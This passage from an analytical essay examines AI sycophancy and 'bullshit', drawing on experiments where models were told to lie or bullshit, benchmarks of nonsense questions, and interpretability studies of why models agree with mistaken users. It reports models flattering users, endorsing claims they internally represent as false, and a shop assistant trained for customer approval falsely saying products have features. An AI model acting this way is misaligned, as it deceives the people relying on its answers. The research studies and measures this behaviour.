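Maverick Morales and colleagues took a more direct approach in *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models*, instructing three models to tell the truth, lie or bullshit. Each instruction described a role, and the bullshitter's was to speak "without regard for whether it is actually true or false". The models answered the same 210 four-option questions many times in each role. Answers chosen without regard to truth should be right about 25 per cent of the time, unless the models tend to pick the right option for some other reason.

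When playing a bullshitter, Gemma answered correctly 11.9 per cent of the time, Qwen 41.2 per cent and GPT-OSS 76.1 per cent. Gemma mostly avoided the correct answer, as a liar would, and GPT-OSS mostly gave it. The truth evidently influenced both models' choices, so neither was indifferent to it.

Even a score of exactly 25 per cent would not have proved indifference, because a model that told the truth on a quarter of the questions and lied on the rest would get the same score. Frankfurt's bullshitter also says whatever serves his purpose rather than answering at random, and these models had no customer to please or product to sell.

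The researchers had expected bullshitting to take the least reasoning, because a bullshitter does not need to work out what is true. Instead, GPT-OSS produced about twice as much reasoning when bullshitting as when telling the truth, and Qwen produced about four times as much. Gemma produced about 10 per cent more in the cases where it reasoned at all.

Contradictory instructions may be part of the reason. Each question came with a request to think carefully, but the role was that of someone who doesn't care about the answer. Qwen's reasoning included questions about whether a bullshitter should answer correctly or "just say something", and whether the role was a test of its truthfulness. Morales and colleagues also suggest that the models had to override a trained tendency to be honest, but the experiment cannot separate this from the effort of interpreting the role.

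The experiment tells us even less about what models do when they aren't told to play a role. The truth-teller was also a role, and every version of the experiment assigned one, so it didn't measure the models' ordinary behaviour. The results show that these models were bad at imitating indifference on request. A model could be bad at this and still become indifferent when a false answer would please the user.

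### Questions that make no sense

A different kind of test asks questions that have no right answer. *BSBench* (2025) gives models 40 impossible tasks, similar to the one in its subtitle, finding the largest prime number, and checks whether they claim to have completed them. *PhantomBench* (2026) asks about concepts that do not exist, so any information a model gives about them is a hallucination by definition. All six main models tested struggled to decline reliably. Larger models and reasoning models often did worse than smaller general-purpose ones.

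BullshitBench, by Peter Gostev, contains 100 questions that combine real terms from medicine, law, finance, physics and software in meaningless ways. Three language models grade each answer as clear pushback, partial recognition or acceptance of the nonsense. According to Arena, a company that compares AI models, the rate of clear pushback in the second version (early 2026) ranged from 2 per cent for GPT-4o-mini to 91 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 reached 78 per cent, and the best models from OpenAI and Google reached 48 per cent. According to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*, every model accepted such questions at least half the time until late 2025.

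The differences between companies suggest that developers can train models to challenge nonsense, as Arena concludes, though it isn't clear from the scores which kind of training works. Size seems to matter less. Larger models did better on average in BullshitBench, unlike in *PhantomBench*, but DeepSeek V3.2, with 685 billion parameters, pushed back only 13 per cent of the time.

To get full marks on BullshitBench, a model must notice the problem with a question, say so clearly and avoid answering as though the question made sense. Ashita Orbis' *BullshitBench v2*, a critique published on a blog, objects that calling the result a detection rate confuses noticing the problem with the other two requirements. When a question used the invented term "fiduciary intensity", Gemini 2.0 Flash replied that this was not a standard legal term, but then defined it and built a scoring system around it.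 All three judges graded this as acceptance of nonsense. Orbis found phrases such as "not a real concept" in 194 of 3,242 answers with the lowest grade, or about 6 per cent. A keyword search is crude, but it shows that some models failed the test after noticing the problem.

Orbis also suggests why more reasoning often lowered the score in Arena. Across 25 comparisons of the same model with different amounts of reasoning, more reasoning helped 8 times, hurt 11 times and made no significant difference 6 times. Scores tended to fall when reasoning made the answer longer, and the grading rules penalise an answer whose helpful part outweighs its objection. Orbis concludes that the drop in scores is an artefact of these rules.

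One of the critique's own examples counts against it. Without reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro answered a legal question by saying that the effect in question was zero. With reasoning, it called this "a magnificent question" and built an answer from signalling theory and the psychology of litigation. Orbis sees deeper understanding in the second answer, but a user who relied on it would be worse off. The judges' score of zero seems right here, whatever effect length has in general.

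The grades are moderately reliable. Orbis calculates an alpha of 0.664 for the three judges, far higher than the alphas for the people who rated Liang and colleagues' four kinds of rhetoric. The judge from OpenAI gave OpenAI's models noticeably more favourable grades than the other two judges did. Anthropic's models came top, but the judge from Anthropic showed little bias towards them.

Asking a model nonsense questions comes closer to Frankfurt's concern than measuring its style, because it tests what the model does when it cannot know the answer. Fisher would count any unchecked answer to such a question as bullshitting. For Frankfurt, it matters whether the model could tell that the question was nonsense. A model that takes an invented legal term for a real one is mistaken, whereas one that recognises the term as invented and still confidently advises the user has disregarded what it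 knows.

BullshitBench gives both the same grade. Gostev could separate them by asking each model, in a new conversation, whether the question makes sense, and comparing its reply with its original answer. A model that called the question meaningless there, after answering it without objection for a user, would be behaving much like the trained assistants in Marketplace.

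## Two explanations of sycophancy

A model that calls a bad business plan brilliant may care only about approval and not about truth, or it may care about truth but care about approval more. Both explanations assume that the model does not share the user's opinion. A third possibility is that the user's opinion changed the model's own estimate, so it agrees sincerely. Frankfurt's concept does not fit all three cases. A developer might have to give the model a concern for truth in the first case, reduce the reward for pleasing people in the second, and teach the model to weigh evidence better in the third.

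### Why a model might agree

The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra described pure approval-seeking in 2021. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) quotes her description of sycophants, who "just want to do whatever it takes to make you short-term happy". Correct answers usually please people, which meets the obvious objection that chatbots get most simple questions right. Someone who asks at what temperature water boils has no favourite answer and would be annoyed by a wrong one. A model that sought only approval would therefore answer such questions accurately and would flatter people who want flattery. The best argument for this view is that a single motive explains both the accuracy and the flattery.

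The case for outweighed concern starts from training. Developers also train models to predict text and to give answers that pass automatic checks, and both kinds of training reward truth to some extent, whether or not the user is pleased. A finished model could therefore tend to say what it represents as true, but give a false answer when that would please the user enough. Many people behave this way. A dinner guest who praises an overcooked fish to please the host would rather have praised a good one, and would probably be more honest if the host asked whether the fish had gone off.

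*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) makes the strongest case that sycophancy is sincere agreement. A useful model has to learn from what people tell it. If a user mentions that a shop moved last week, the model should stop giving the old address. Shapira and colleagues call this in-context updating, and argue that a model goes wrong when it gives a user's unsupported assertion more weight than it deserves, which can happen even if the model isn't seeking approval.

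Bayes' rule shows how this could happen. It multiplies the odds that a claim is true by how many times more likely the user is to make the claim if it is true than if it is false. Suppose a model gives a claim a probability of 10 per cent, or odds of 1 to 9. If people make such claims four times as often when they are true, the odds become 4 to 9, or 31 per cent, and the model should still disagree. A model that multiplied the odds by 20 instead of 4 would reach 20 to 9, or 69 per cent. It would then agree sincerely, and its mistake would be credulity. Shapira and colleagues use Bayes' rule only as a standard for judging whether a change of answer is justified, and don't claim that models calculate like this.

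Some researchers would not call all of this sycophancy. *BASIL* (2025) points out that a prompt meant to induce sycophancy may contain real evidence, so changing the answer may be rational. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) applies the term only when the user signals a belief or preference, the model moves towards it, and the answer becomes less sound as a result. Genuine agreement alone does not qualify. A credulous model would still meet all three conditions, because it gives up a well-founded answer for a poorly founded one.

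Sincere agreement explains flattery less well. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) separates agreeing with a false claim from praising the person who made it, and gives the example of a model that calls a user brilliant for believing that 18 − 12 = 5. Even a model that accepted the sum would have no reason to think the user brilliant for believing it. Shapira and colleagues limit their explanation to disputes about facts.

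### Concern and pressure in one formula

A simple formula covers both pure approval-seeking and outweighed concern:

log-odds of saying "true" = w × b + approval pressure.

The log-odds are ln(P / (1 − P)), where P is the probability that the model says "true", so log-odds of 0 mean an even chance. The model's belief, b, is +1 if it represents the claim as true and −1 if it represents it as false. The weight w is the model's concern for truth in the functional sense, and the pressure is positive when the user would like to hear "true". In pure approval-seeking, w is 0, while in outweighed concern it is positive but smaller than the pressure.

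The table shows what a model with w = 2 would do if it believed half the claims and disbelieved the other half.

| Approval pressure | Says "true" when it believes the claim | Says "true" when it does not | Bullshit Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 12% | 0.24 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 50% | 0.45 |
| 4 | 99.8% | 88% | 0.76 |
| 6 | 99.97% | 98.2% | 0.91 |

The index rises from 0.24 to 0.91 even though the model's concern for truth stays the same. If w is 0, the index is 1 at any fixed pressure, because belief has no effect on the answers. A single high reading could therefore result from a lack of concern for truth, strong pressure, or measurement errors.

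The answers contain more information than the index. Under a pressure of 6, the model in the table would answer "false" about nine times in 1,000 claims, almost always about claims it disbelieves. A model with w = 0 that answered "false" equally often would do so about as often for claims it believes as for claims it disbelieves. Small samples would hide this difference. With 100 claims, the model in the table has about a 40 per cent chance of never answering "false", which would leave the index undefined.

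Researchers can estimate w by subtracting the log-odds of "true" for disbelieved claims from the log-odds for believed ones, which cancels out the pressure, and halving the result. They can do this roughly for Marketplace, the simulated shop, by using the assistant's product list as a proxy for its beliefs and counting "uncertain" as not saying yes. For Llama-3-8b, w fell from about 2.0 to 1.5 after training for customer satisfaction, while the pressure rose from about 0 to 2.3. For Llama-2-7b, w fell from 1.3 to 1.0 and the pressure rose from −0.1 to 1.9.

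By these estimates, training added a lot of pressure and reduced concern for truth by about a quarter. The added pressure alone would have cut the product list's effect on Llama-3-8b's yes answers from 76 percentage points to about 41, which accounts for most of the drop to the 30 measured after training. The real loss of concern may be smaller, because averaging over scenarios with different amounts of pressure underestimates w. The formula also doesn't account for answers of "I don't know".

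Sincere agreement changes b but not the pressure. If a user persuades a model with w = 2 that a claim is true, b goes from −1 to +1, and the model says "true" 88 per cent of the time. A model with the same w that still disbelieves the claim also says "true" 88 per cent of the time under a pressure of 4, so nobody could tell the two models apart from these answers.

The index would not settle it either, because the result depends on when researchers measure the model's beliefs. Suppose users endorse half the claims at random and the model always comes to share their opinion. The index is 0.24 if researchers measure the model's beliefs after the user has spoken, but 1 if they use its beliefs from before the conversation. The earlier measurement would make a sincere but gullible model look completely indifferent to truth.

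### Tests that could separate the explanations

Each explanation makes different predictions about what would happen if researchers changed one thing at a time.

| Test | Pure approval-seeking | Outweighed concern | Sincere agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask a neutral question to which a true and a false answer would please equally | Belief makes no difference | The answer follows belief | The answer follows belief |
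| Make the user want an answer more, without adding evidence | Any pressure tips the answer | The model gives way once pressure exceeds w | No effect |
| Hide the answer from the user | The model stops yielding | The model stops yielding | The model still yields |
| Make a false answer costlier to the user | No effect unless approval changes | The model may yield less | The model's estimate stays the same |
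| Look for an internal signal that the claim is false | Any such signal has no effect on the answer | The signal is present and resists the pressure | The signal weakens once the user speaks |

Neutral questions are common in this research, but researchers usually don't require both answers to please the user equally. Ying and colleagues first asked a model science and mathematics questions with no added context. They then repeated each question with an answer from the user and an invented biography, such as one describing a mathematics doctorate from Berkeley. If the model switched to the user's answer, they called this "sycophantic lying". But a mathematician's opinion is evidence about a mathematical question, so it may have changed what the model represented as true. Whether the new answer is a lie depends on what the model represents as true when it gives that answer, and the neutral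 question shows only what it represented before it read the biography.

A correct answer to a neutral question doesn't refute pure approval-seeking either, since users like correct answers. A better test would hold approval constant. Suppose a user wants a compliment on her essay and would be equally happy to hear that her argument is original or that her sources are well chosen. She can't check either claim, and the model internally represents only one as true. A model with any concern for truth should choose that one more often, while a pure approval-seeker has no reason to.

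In *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) measure how unsure a model is by asking it a neutral multiple-choice question up to 100 times and calculating the entropy of its answers, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is each option's share of the answers. Entropy is 0 if the model always chooses the same option and 1 if it divides its answers equally between two. They then suggest a new wrong option and see whether the model switches to it. They argue that if models yielded only because of sycophancy learned in training, yielding would not depend on uncertainty. They find that it usually does depend on uncertainty, and attribute this to the model's lack of knowledge.

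That argument works against pure approval-seeking but not against outweighed concern. An unsure model has a b near 0, so even a strong concern for truth gives it little reason to resist. With w = 2 and a pressure of 1, a model that firmly disbelieves a claim endorses it 27 per cent of the time, and a completely undecided model endorses it 73 per cent. Guo and colleagues treat yielding at zero entropy as pure sycophancy, but a model can choose the same option every time and still be open to persuasion. It may reach the same answer each time through a chain of reasoning that it would reconsider if someone questioned a step.

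Graded pressure would be more informative if researchers separated wishes from evidence. "I'm a doctor, and I'm sure this is safe" shows what the user wants to hear but also gives a reason to believe it, whereas "I really hope this is safe" shows only the wish. If a model yields more as the hope gets stronger, it is responding to approval. Marketplace came close to this test. Its customers wanted a feature but never claimed that the cheapest product had it, so sincere agreement with them cannot explain what the assistants said. Shapira and colleagues instead vary the evidence, by telling the model what percentage of earlier questions a source answered correctly. Sincere agreement predicts that a model will yield more as this percentage rises.

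The pressure at which a model endorses a disbelieved claim half the time equals w, so a graded test could measure how much pressure its concern for truth can withstand. Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, propose a related measurement. They challenge a model both when its first answer is wrong and when it is right. H is the share of valid corrections it accepts, F is the share of false ones it accepts, and z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. They then calculate

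d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)].

The first number measures how well the model tells corrections from manipulation, and the second how reluctant it is to give way at all. A model that accepts 80 per cent of valid corrections and 60 per cent of false ones has a d′ of 0.59, as does one that accepts 40 and 20 per cent. The second model looks much less sycophantic only because it is more reluctant to give way. d′ measures whether the model can recognise a good correction when it reconsiders. Unlike w, it does not measure whether answers follow the model's original beliefs, since the model initially disagrees with the user whether the correction is valid or false.

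If results were the same at every level of a graded test, they would be hard to interpret. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) reports that the style of pressure made little difference, but that models yielded more when a claim was harder to check. That could mean the models were persuaded, or that they held only weak beliefs, which the pressure overcame.

Hiding the answer from the user tests more directly whether a model is seeking approval. Shapira and colleagues told models either that the user would see their answer or that only an independent grader would. In both cases, they said that the score depended only on factual correctness. They found little difference between the two cases, as we would expect if the models sincerely agreed with the user. They also checked that the models understood who would see the answer and could use this information when it mattered. But training may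 still have given the models a habit of agreeing regardless of who will see the answer.

They also test cases where the user and an outside source support different wrong answers. If the source is more reliable, a model that seeks approval should still give the user's answer, while a model that weighs evidence should give the source's. This is the stronger of their two tests because a habit of pleasing the user could not easily explain a preference for the source.

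Raising the stakes is the least reliable test. A model might refuse to endorse a dangerous falsehood because its developers trained it to avoid harm, without any concern for truth. Basta and colleagues also put models in the role of a customer-support agent that could change an account only for verified users. Models that readily gave up correct answers often kept to this rule, which shows that yielding in conversation need not carry over to actions. But a model can follow such a rule, too, without any concern for truth. A fairer test would keep the claim the same and change only what depends on it, for example by asking about a train time first out of curiosity and then in order to catch the train.

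Researchers can look for the remaining evidence inside the model. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) asks whether a sycophantic model fails to detect the user's error or detects it and agrees regardless. Pandey looks for attention heads (parts of the network that pass information between words) that carry a signal that a statement is wrong, then switches them off. If the signal had no influence on the answer, as pure approval-seeking implies, this should change nothing. If the signal had been making the model less likely to give in, the model should agree more often, and Pandey reports that it did. Finding the signal alone would not rule out indifference, because even a completely indifferent model might contain it.

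*When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) traces the stage of processing at which a model's preference shifts towards the user's answer. A late shift can look like an override of what the model represents as true, but it is also consistent with a sincere change of belief, since a model that revises its belief must also start from its earlier view. Distinguishing the two requires a separate measure of whether the model still represents the user's claim as false after the shift.

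Shapira and colleagues tested whether a model relies on the same weights to agree with mistaken users and to accept corrections from textbooks and experts. They set to zero 1,000 of the model's billions of weights, chosen because removing them should make it agree less with mistaken users. If those weights served only to please users, the model should have accepted as many corrections from textbooks and experts as before. It accepted fewer, which suggests that the two behaviours partly depend on the same weights. This is good evidence against a mechanism used only for pleasing users, but weaker evidence of sincerity, because the shared weights might just help the model repeat an answer from the prompt, whether or not it has accepted that answer.

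### Whether a sycophant lies or bullshits

A model that sincerely agrees with a user is neither lying nor bullshitting. In *On Lying*, written in about 395, St Augustine says that a liar has a "double heart", thinking one thing and saying another. Someone who states a falsehood he thinks is true "may be called erring and rash", but he is not lying. Augustine adds that he may still be at fault for believing what he ought not to believe, which fairly describes a model that gives too much weight to a user's word.

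A model that seeks only approval is bullshitting by Frankfurt's definition, because the falsity of a statement gives it no reason to make the statement or avoid it. If the model internally represents the statement as false, it may also be lying, just as Frankfurt allowed that advertisers may both lie and bullshit.

Outweighed concern is the disputed case, and Frankfurt's discussion of Augustine bears on it. Augustine lists eight kinds of lie, seven of which people tell for some further end. Frankfurt reports that Augustine regards these seven as told unwillingly, because the speaker wants the end and not the deception. One of them is the lie told to please. Augustine writes in *On Lying* that people who tell such lies "would rather please by saying things that were true", but prefer lying to silence if they can't find anything both true and pleasant. This description matches outweighed concern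 almost exactly, and it also predicts the result of the test with two equally welcome compliments.

Augustine doesn't deny that such people lie, only that they are liars in the strict sense, since they don't love falsehood for its own sake. In the formula, Frankfurt's account in terms of reasons makes w positive, however small, for most people, negative for Augustine's true liar, and 0 for the bullshitter. A model is therefore lying when it says something it represents as false because approval outweighed its concern for truth.

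There are still reasons to call it bullshit. A liar wants his hearer to believe something false, but the user already believes that the business plan is good. The model may be aiming only to please the user, whatever the user thinks of the plan, just as Frankfurt's orator does not care what his audience thinks of the Founding Fathers. One reply is that agreement pleases people only if they think it is sincere, so the model has to misrepresent what it believes. Frankfurt says that lies misrepresent the speaker's beliefs and that bullshit need not. The orator also gives a false impression of himself, but he need not think that anything he says about the Founders is false. The sycophantic model is closer to the liar because it internally represents its statement as false.

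Stokke and Fallis's test more strongly supports calling this bullshit. Under a pressure of 6, the model in the first table would endorse a claim at least 98 per cent of the time, whether or not it believed the claim. The model has some concern for truth, but that concern almost never affects what it says. It therefore also largely fits Frankfurt's looser description of the bullshitter as someone to whom the truth of his statements is "of no central interest".

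The loose description is too broad to settle the matter, however, because it also covers almost every ordinary liar. Frankfurt's account, which is based on a speaker's reasons, should be used to decide what kind of speaker the model is. Stokke and Fallis's test is still useful for judging a particular statement, which may be both a lie and bullshit.

Liang and colleagues class sycophancy as a form of bullshit. They define it in one place as insincere flattery and agreement to please, and in another as seeking approval "irrespective of factual accuracy". The second definition requires indifference to truth, so it fits only pure approval-seeking. The first also covers the people Augustine describes who lie to please others.

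Their own Marketplace models did some of each. When the list showed that a feature was absent and the assistant said it was present, the estimates of w suggest that the truth still counted against the answer but the pressure outweighed it, which makes the answer more like a lie. When the list didn't mention the feature, the assistant had no belief to contradict, but it usually said the feature was present anyway. This is the talk without knowledge that Frankfurt called bullshit.

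## Evidence on why models are sycophantic

A sycophantic model may seek only approval, may care about truth but care more about approval, or may sincerely but too readily believe what users tell it. On questions of fact, the evidence counts most heavily against the first explanation. The other two are harder to tell apart because most experiments pressure a model by giving it the user's opinion, which is also evidence about the right answer.

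### The push towards yes in Marketplace

Marketplace, the simulated shop, avoids this difficulty because its customers never claimed that a product had the feature they wanted. Liang and colleagues did not apply the formula for concern and pressure to their published percentages. When it is applied, truth loses only about a quarter of its weight during training, while the added pressure multiplies the odds of a yes by about 10 for Llama-3-8b and 7 for Llama-2-7b. This favours the view that a concern for truth remained but approval outweighed it.

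The estimate of a quarter is rough. The weight of truth fell by 0.46 ± 0.20 for Llama-3-8b and by 0.35 ± 0.23 for Llama-2-7b, with margins based on the variation between five rounds of evaluation. The facts probably lost some of their effect, but the loss could be anywhere from a tenth to two fifths. The margins don't account for variation between training runs.

The result also depends on the choice of scale. Measured in percentage points, the facts' effect on how often Llama-3-8b answered yes fell by 60 per cent. Log-odds are the right scale if concern and pressure add together, as the formula assumes, but percentages better reflect what a customer experiences. Liang and colleagues used a statistic that also compares raw frequencies, and concluded that the trained model's behaviour had become "largely indifferent" to the truth.

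A more serious problem is that the percentages pool 1,200 scenarios. They would look the same if the trained Llama-3-8b always said yes in 68 per cent of scenarios, whatever its product list showed, and always followed the list in another 30 per cent. An average weight would then describe neither its pure approval-seeking in most scenarios nor its honesty in most of the rest. Asking about each scenario many times would help to distinguish these possibilities. If the model switches between the two policies from one scenario to another, its answers to any one scenario should hardly vary, whereas the formula predicts that they often will.

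### The user's opinion and other people's

If a model agrees because it is credulous, a claim should influence it equally whoever makes it, but if it agrees to please the user, the user's own opinion should influence it more. Three studies test for this difference, and all find that the user's opinion has some extra influence.

*When Truth Is Overridden* tested seven models with about seven billion parameters each on multiple-choice exam questions. When the user said they believed a randomly chosen wrong answer, the models gave that answer 63.7 per cent of the time on average, ranging from 46.6 to 95.1 per cent. In another version, the opinion came from someone with a stated level of expertise. The models agreed more often when the prompt stated the opinion in the first person ("I believe") than in the third ("they believe"), by an average of 13.6 per cent.

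*BASIL* measures the same difference using models' stated probabilities. The models predicted how a conversation would end, or judged whether an action was moral or whether it would be acceptable in a particular country. They gave a probability after reading some evidence, again when the prompt added that a named person believed in one outcome, and again when the prompt said that the user did. The table shows the resulting changes in log-odds.

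| Model | Effect of another person's opinion | Extra effect if the opinion is the user's |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

The extra effect was statistically significant in all six models, though it multiplied the odds by 3.2 in the smallest Llama and by only 1.07 in Claude Haiku 4.5. It is hard to justify as a response to evidence, because nothing in the prompt suggests that the user knows more than the other person. It is therefore a sign of approval pressure, or at least of a habit of siding with the user. In GPT-4o-mini, however, about four fifths of the total shift came from the presence of an opinion, regardless of whose it was, as we would expect from a credulous model.

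*BASIL* also tests whether the user's opinion makes a model less rational. It asks the model how likely an outcome is, and how likely some evidence would be with and without that outcome. It then uses Bayes' rule to calculate what the model should conclude from the evidence, and counts the distance between this result and the model's stated answer as the error. Adding the user's opinion changed the typical error by between −0.03 and +0.06 on a probability scale from 0 to 1, depending on the model. Errors generally rose when the model had already moved too far towards the outcome and the user pushed it further, but moving further in the wrong direction necessarily increases the error.

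These figures cannot show whether models give a user's opinion too much weight, because the Bayesian standard gives it none. A model that treated the opinion as slight evidence and adjusted its answer by the right amount would still count as making an error.

*BASIL* also trained the smallest Llama on 600 of the model's own most consistent answers. The extra effect of the user's opinion fell from 1.16 to 0.12, but the effect of another person's opinion rose from −0.04 to 0.66. The model learned to treat the two opinions more alike, but not to disregard unsupported ones.

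The third study, by Shapira and colleagues, tested four much more capable models: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. These models also followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than from a friend or a stranger. But experts, textbooks and other apparently credible sources influenced them far more than the user did.

### Whether better evidence has more effect

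A model that sincerely updates its view should yield more to a professor than to a beginner. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, users described themselves as one or the other, and this changed the rate of agreement by no more than 4.4 per cent in any model. The researchers also examined the activations of two models and found that they barely differed between levels of expertise. This suggests that the models either weren't weighing the user's opinion as evidence or were doing it very badly.

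Shapira and colleagues found the opposite in the newer models they tested. They told the models that a source was right 20, 50 or 90 per cent of the time, and the higher the figure, the more often the models followed the source's wrong answers. When the user and a credible source gave different wrong answers, models that changed their answer sided with the source more often than with the user. This is good evidence against pure approval-seeking.

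The two studies may disagree because their models differ so much. Three of the seven models in the earlier study (OPT, Falcon and Pythia) were pretrained but not trained on human feedback. They had probably learned few of the exam answers, so an opinion had little to override. Yet even these models gave the user's answer at least 46.6 per cent of the time, which shows that a model can agree with users without being trained to win approval. It may just be producing likely text, since people who name an answer often go on to confirm it. The earlier study's users also claimed to be experts themselves, whereas the later study's users cited an expert or a textbook.

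Following a good source can be reasonable even when its answer is wrong. Suppose a question has ten options, and a model gives its own answer a probability of 90 per cent and another option 5 per cent, so the odds are 18 to 1 in favour of its own answer over the other. A source then names the other option. If the source is right with probability p and otherwise picks each of the nine wrong options equally often, its answer multiplies the odds in favour of the option it named by 9p / (1 − p).

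| Source's accuracy | Multiplier | Resulting odds for the source's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.25 | 1 to 8 |
| 50% | 9 | 1 to 2 |
| 90% | 81 | 4.5 to 1 |

The model should keep its answer in the first two cases and change it in the third. The case for changing is weaker if the source's mistakes cluster on tempting options, and Shapira and colleagues deliberately chose tempting ones. If half the source's mistakes were on the one tempting option, 90 per cent accuracy would only bring the odds to even. So a model that defers to a source with a good record may be reasoning well, and it is clearly at fault only when it defers to an unsupported "I believe".

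Hiding the answer from the user made little difference to these models. This is weaker evidence against approval-seeking than it seems, because Shapira and colleagues always told the models that only factual correctness affected the score. A model that sought approval to get a higher score therefore had no reason to please the user, whether or not the user would see its answer.

Differences between models are more informative. Shapira and colleagues measured how often each model adopted a suggestion that conflicted with its first answer. In half the questions, the first answer was wrong and the suggestion was right. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21 per cent of suggestions from users and 27 per cent of those from reliable sources. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78 and 98 per cent, respectively.

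Opus 5 is much less sycophantic than Sonnet 5 by the usual measure, mainly because it rarely changed its answers. Attributing a suggestion to a reliable source multiplied the odds that Opus 5 would adopt it by only about 1.4, compared with about 14 for Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5 deferred too readily, but it distinguished much better between a user and an expert. An ideal model would combine Opus 5's resistance to users with Sonnet 5's responsiveness to experts.

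The same trade-off appeared when Shapira and colleagues instructed models not to be sycophantic. The instructions mentioned only the user, yet the models also became less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources. Across the four newer models, the drop in sycophancy and the drop in accepting corrections had a correlation of 0.87. If deference to users were a separate habit of seeking approval, there would be no obvious reason for the two to fall together. The result favours sincere agreement as the explanation, although the models may just have applied the instructions too broadly.

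### Inside the model

Studies of what happens inside a model under pressure reach conflicting conclusions. *When Truth Is Overridden* examined which answer Llama-3.1-8B would give if its processing stopped at each layer. For each of the four options, it calculated

score(x) = (lₓ − lowest l) / (highest l − lowest l),

where lₓ is the number from which the network computes the probability of option x. The favourite option scores 1 and the least favoured 0. Without an opinion in the prompt, the correct answer pulled ahead between about layers 16 and 19. With a wrong opinion in the prompt, the user's answer pulled ahead instead.

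The researchers describe this as an override of what the model has learned. But they also report that when the user gives an opinion, the model "never establishes a strong preference for the correct answer". An override would be easier to recognise if the model first preferred the correct answer and then lost that preference. The finding fits sincere agreement with the user at least as well. However, the method tracks only which answer the model is about to give, so the model could still represent the user's claim as false elsewhere in its activations.

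In a further experiment, the researchers copied Llama's activations at layer 32, its last layer, from a prompt without the user's opinion into one that included it. Agreement with the user fell by 36 per cent. By that layer, the model has nearly finished computing its answer, so the experiment provides little evidence about what led to that answer.

Pandey concludes that models detect the user's error and agree anyway. In each of twelve open models, Pandey identified the attention heads that responded most differently to true and false statements and, separately, those that responded most differently to users who were right and users who were wrong. The two groups overlapped by 40 to 87 per cent, depending on the model. Switching off the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, raised its agreement with mistaken users from 28 to 81 per cent, but its accuracy in judging statements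 barely changed, from 69 to 70 per cent.

This is the best evidence from inside a model that sycophantic models have a concern for truth that is outweighed, and it extends to larger models. When Pandey removed the direction in Gemma-2-27B's activations that separates mistaken users from correct ones, the model's agreement with mistaken users rose from 10.5 to 100 per cent.

But Pandey identifies the heads by averaging over many prompts, and Gemma-2-2B normally resisted mistaken users 72 per cent of the time. The error signal could come mainly from those cases and be weak in the 28 per cent where the model gave in. If so, the model might have sincerely changed its view whenever it agreed. Measuring the signal only where the model gave in would test this. The accuracy check is also uninformative for Qwen3-8B, which scored 50 per cent both before and after its heads were switched off, the same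 as guessing on true-or-false questions if half the statements are true.

Updates to existing models provide further evidence. When Meta retrained Llama-3.1-70B into Llama-3.3-70B, the rate of sycophancy fell from 39 to 3.5 per cent. Of the 72 heads that reacted most to mistaken users, 57 were also among the 72 that reacted most to false statements before the update, and 51 were after it. In another pair of models, Mistral-7B and its retrained version Zephyr-7B, sycophancy rose 3.6-fold, but the relation between the two kinds of head barely changed. Pandey interprets this as training that changes how often a model gives in without removing its ability to detect the error. Marketplace showed a similar pattern, with a large change in pressure and a smaller one in the effect of truth.

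*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* is also evidence that sycophantic models don't sincerely agree with users. If a sycophantic model had come to share the user's view, its activations should resemble those of a model that agrees with a user who is right. Instead, the study found separate directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement, and found that strengthening or weakening one did not affect the other. The two directions may differ only in whether the model represents the user's claim as true. Even then, a sycophantic model would be agreeing with a claim it represents as false, so its agreement would not be sincere.

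These findings seem to conflict with the experiment in which Shapira and colleagues set 1,000 weights to zero, making models less sycophantic but also less willing to accept good corrections. They later repeated the search for weights using only claims from reliable sources and no user opinions. About a third of the weights they found were the same as before, compared with 70 to 85 per cent when they repeated the original search with fresh examples. The two behaviours therefore depend on some of the same weights, but not all.

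Both results can be right, even for Llama-3.1-8B, which both studies included. Removing the parts Pandey found makes a model yield more, while removing the parts Shapira and colleagues found makes it yield less. Pandey's parts may signal that a claim is false, and the others may make the model adopt whatever the prompt asserts. If so, truth is outweighed, but often by a general tendency to adopt claims rather than by a desire for approval.

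This readiness isn't necessarily belief. Shapira and colleagues found that the altered models' reduction in sycophancy carried over to new forms of pressure, and their tests included prompts based on the user's desires. A desire is no evidence that a claim is true, so the weights they removed probably did more than help the models assess evidence.

This evidence explains little about flattery where there is no factual answer, such as praise for a bad poem. Shapira and colleagues found no consistent sign that the same weights supported excessive praise of a user's work or approval of a user's moral views. In Pandey's models, agreement with opinions used some of the same heads as agreement with factual errors, but the activation direction for opinion agreement was nearly at right angles to the direction for factual correctness. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal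 Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, found that Gemma-3-12B represented factual and opinion sycophancy in a more unified way than Llama-3.1-8B did, so fixing one kind in Llama might not fix the other.

### Saying the opposite under pressure

Because a user's opinion is also evidence, experiments that apply pressure without offering an opinion are especially useful. *The MASK Benchmark* does this in many of its scenarios. The model first answers a prompt designed to encourage a lie, and another language model determines what the answer claims. The model then answers questions about the same fact three times without the pressure. If these replies are consistent, they count as the model's belief, and a claim that contradicts them counts as a lie. The benchmark separately records cases where the model avoids the question under pressure or its later replies are inconsistent.

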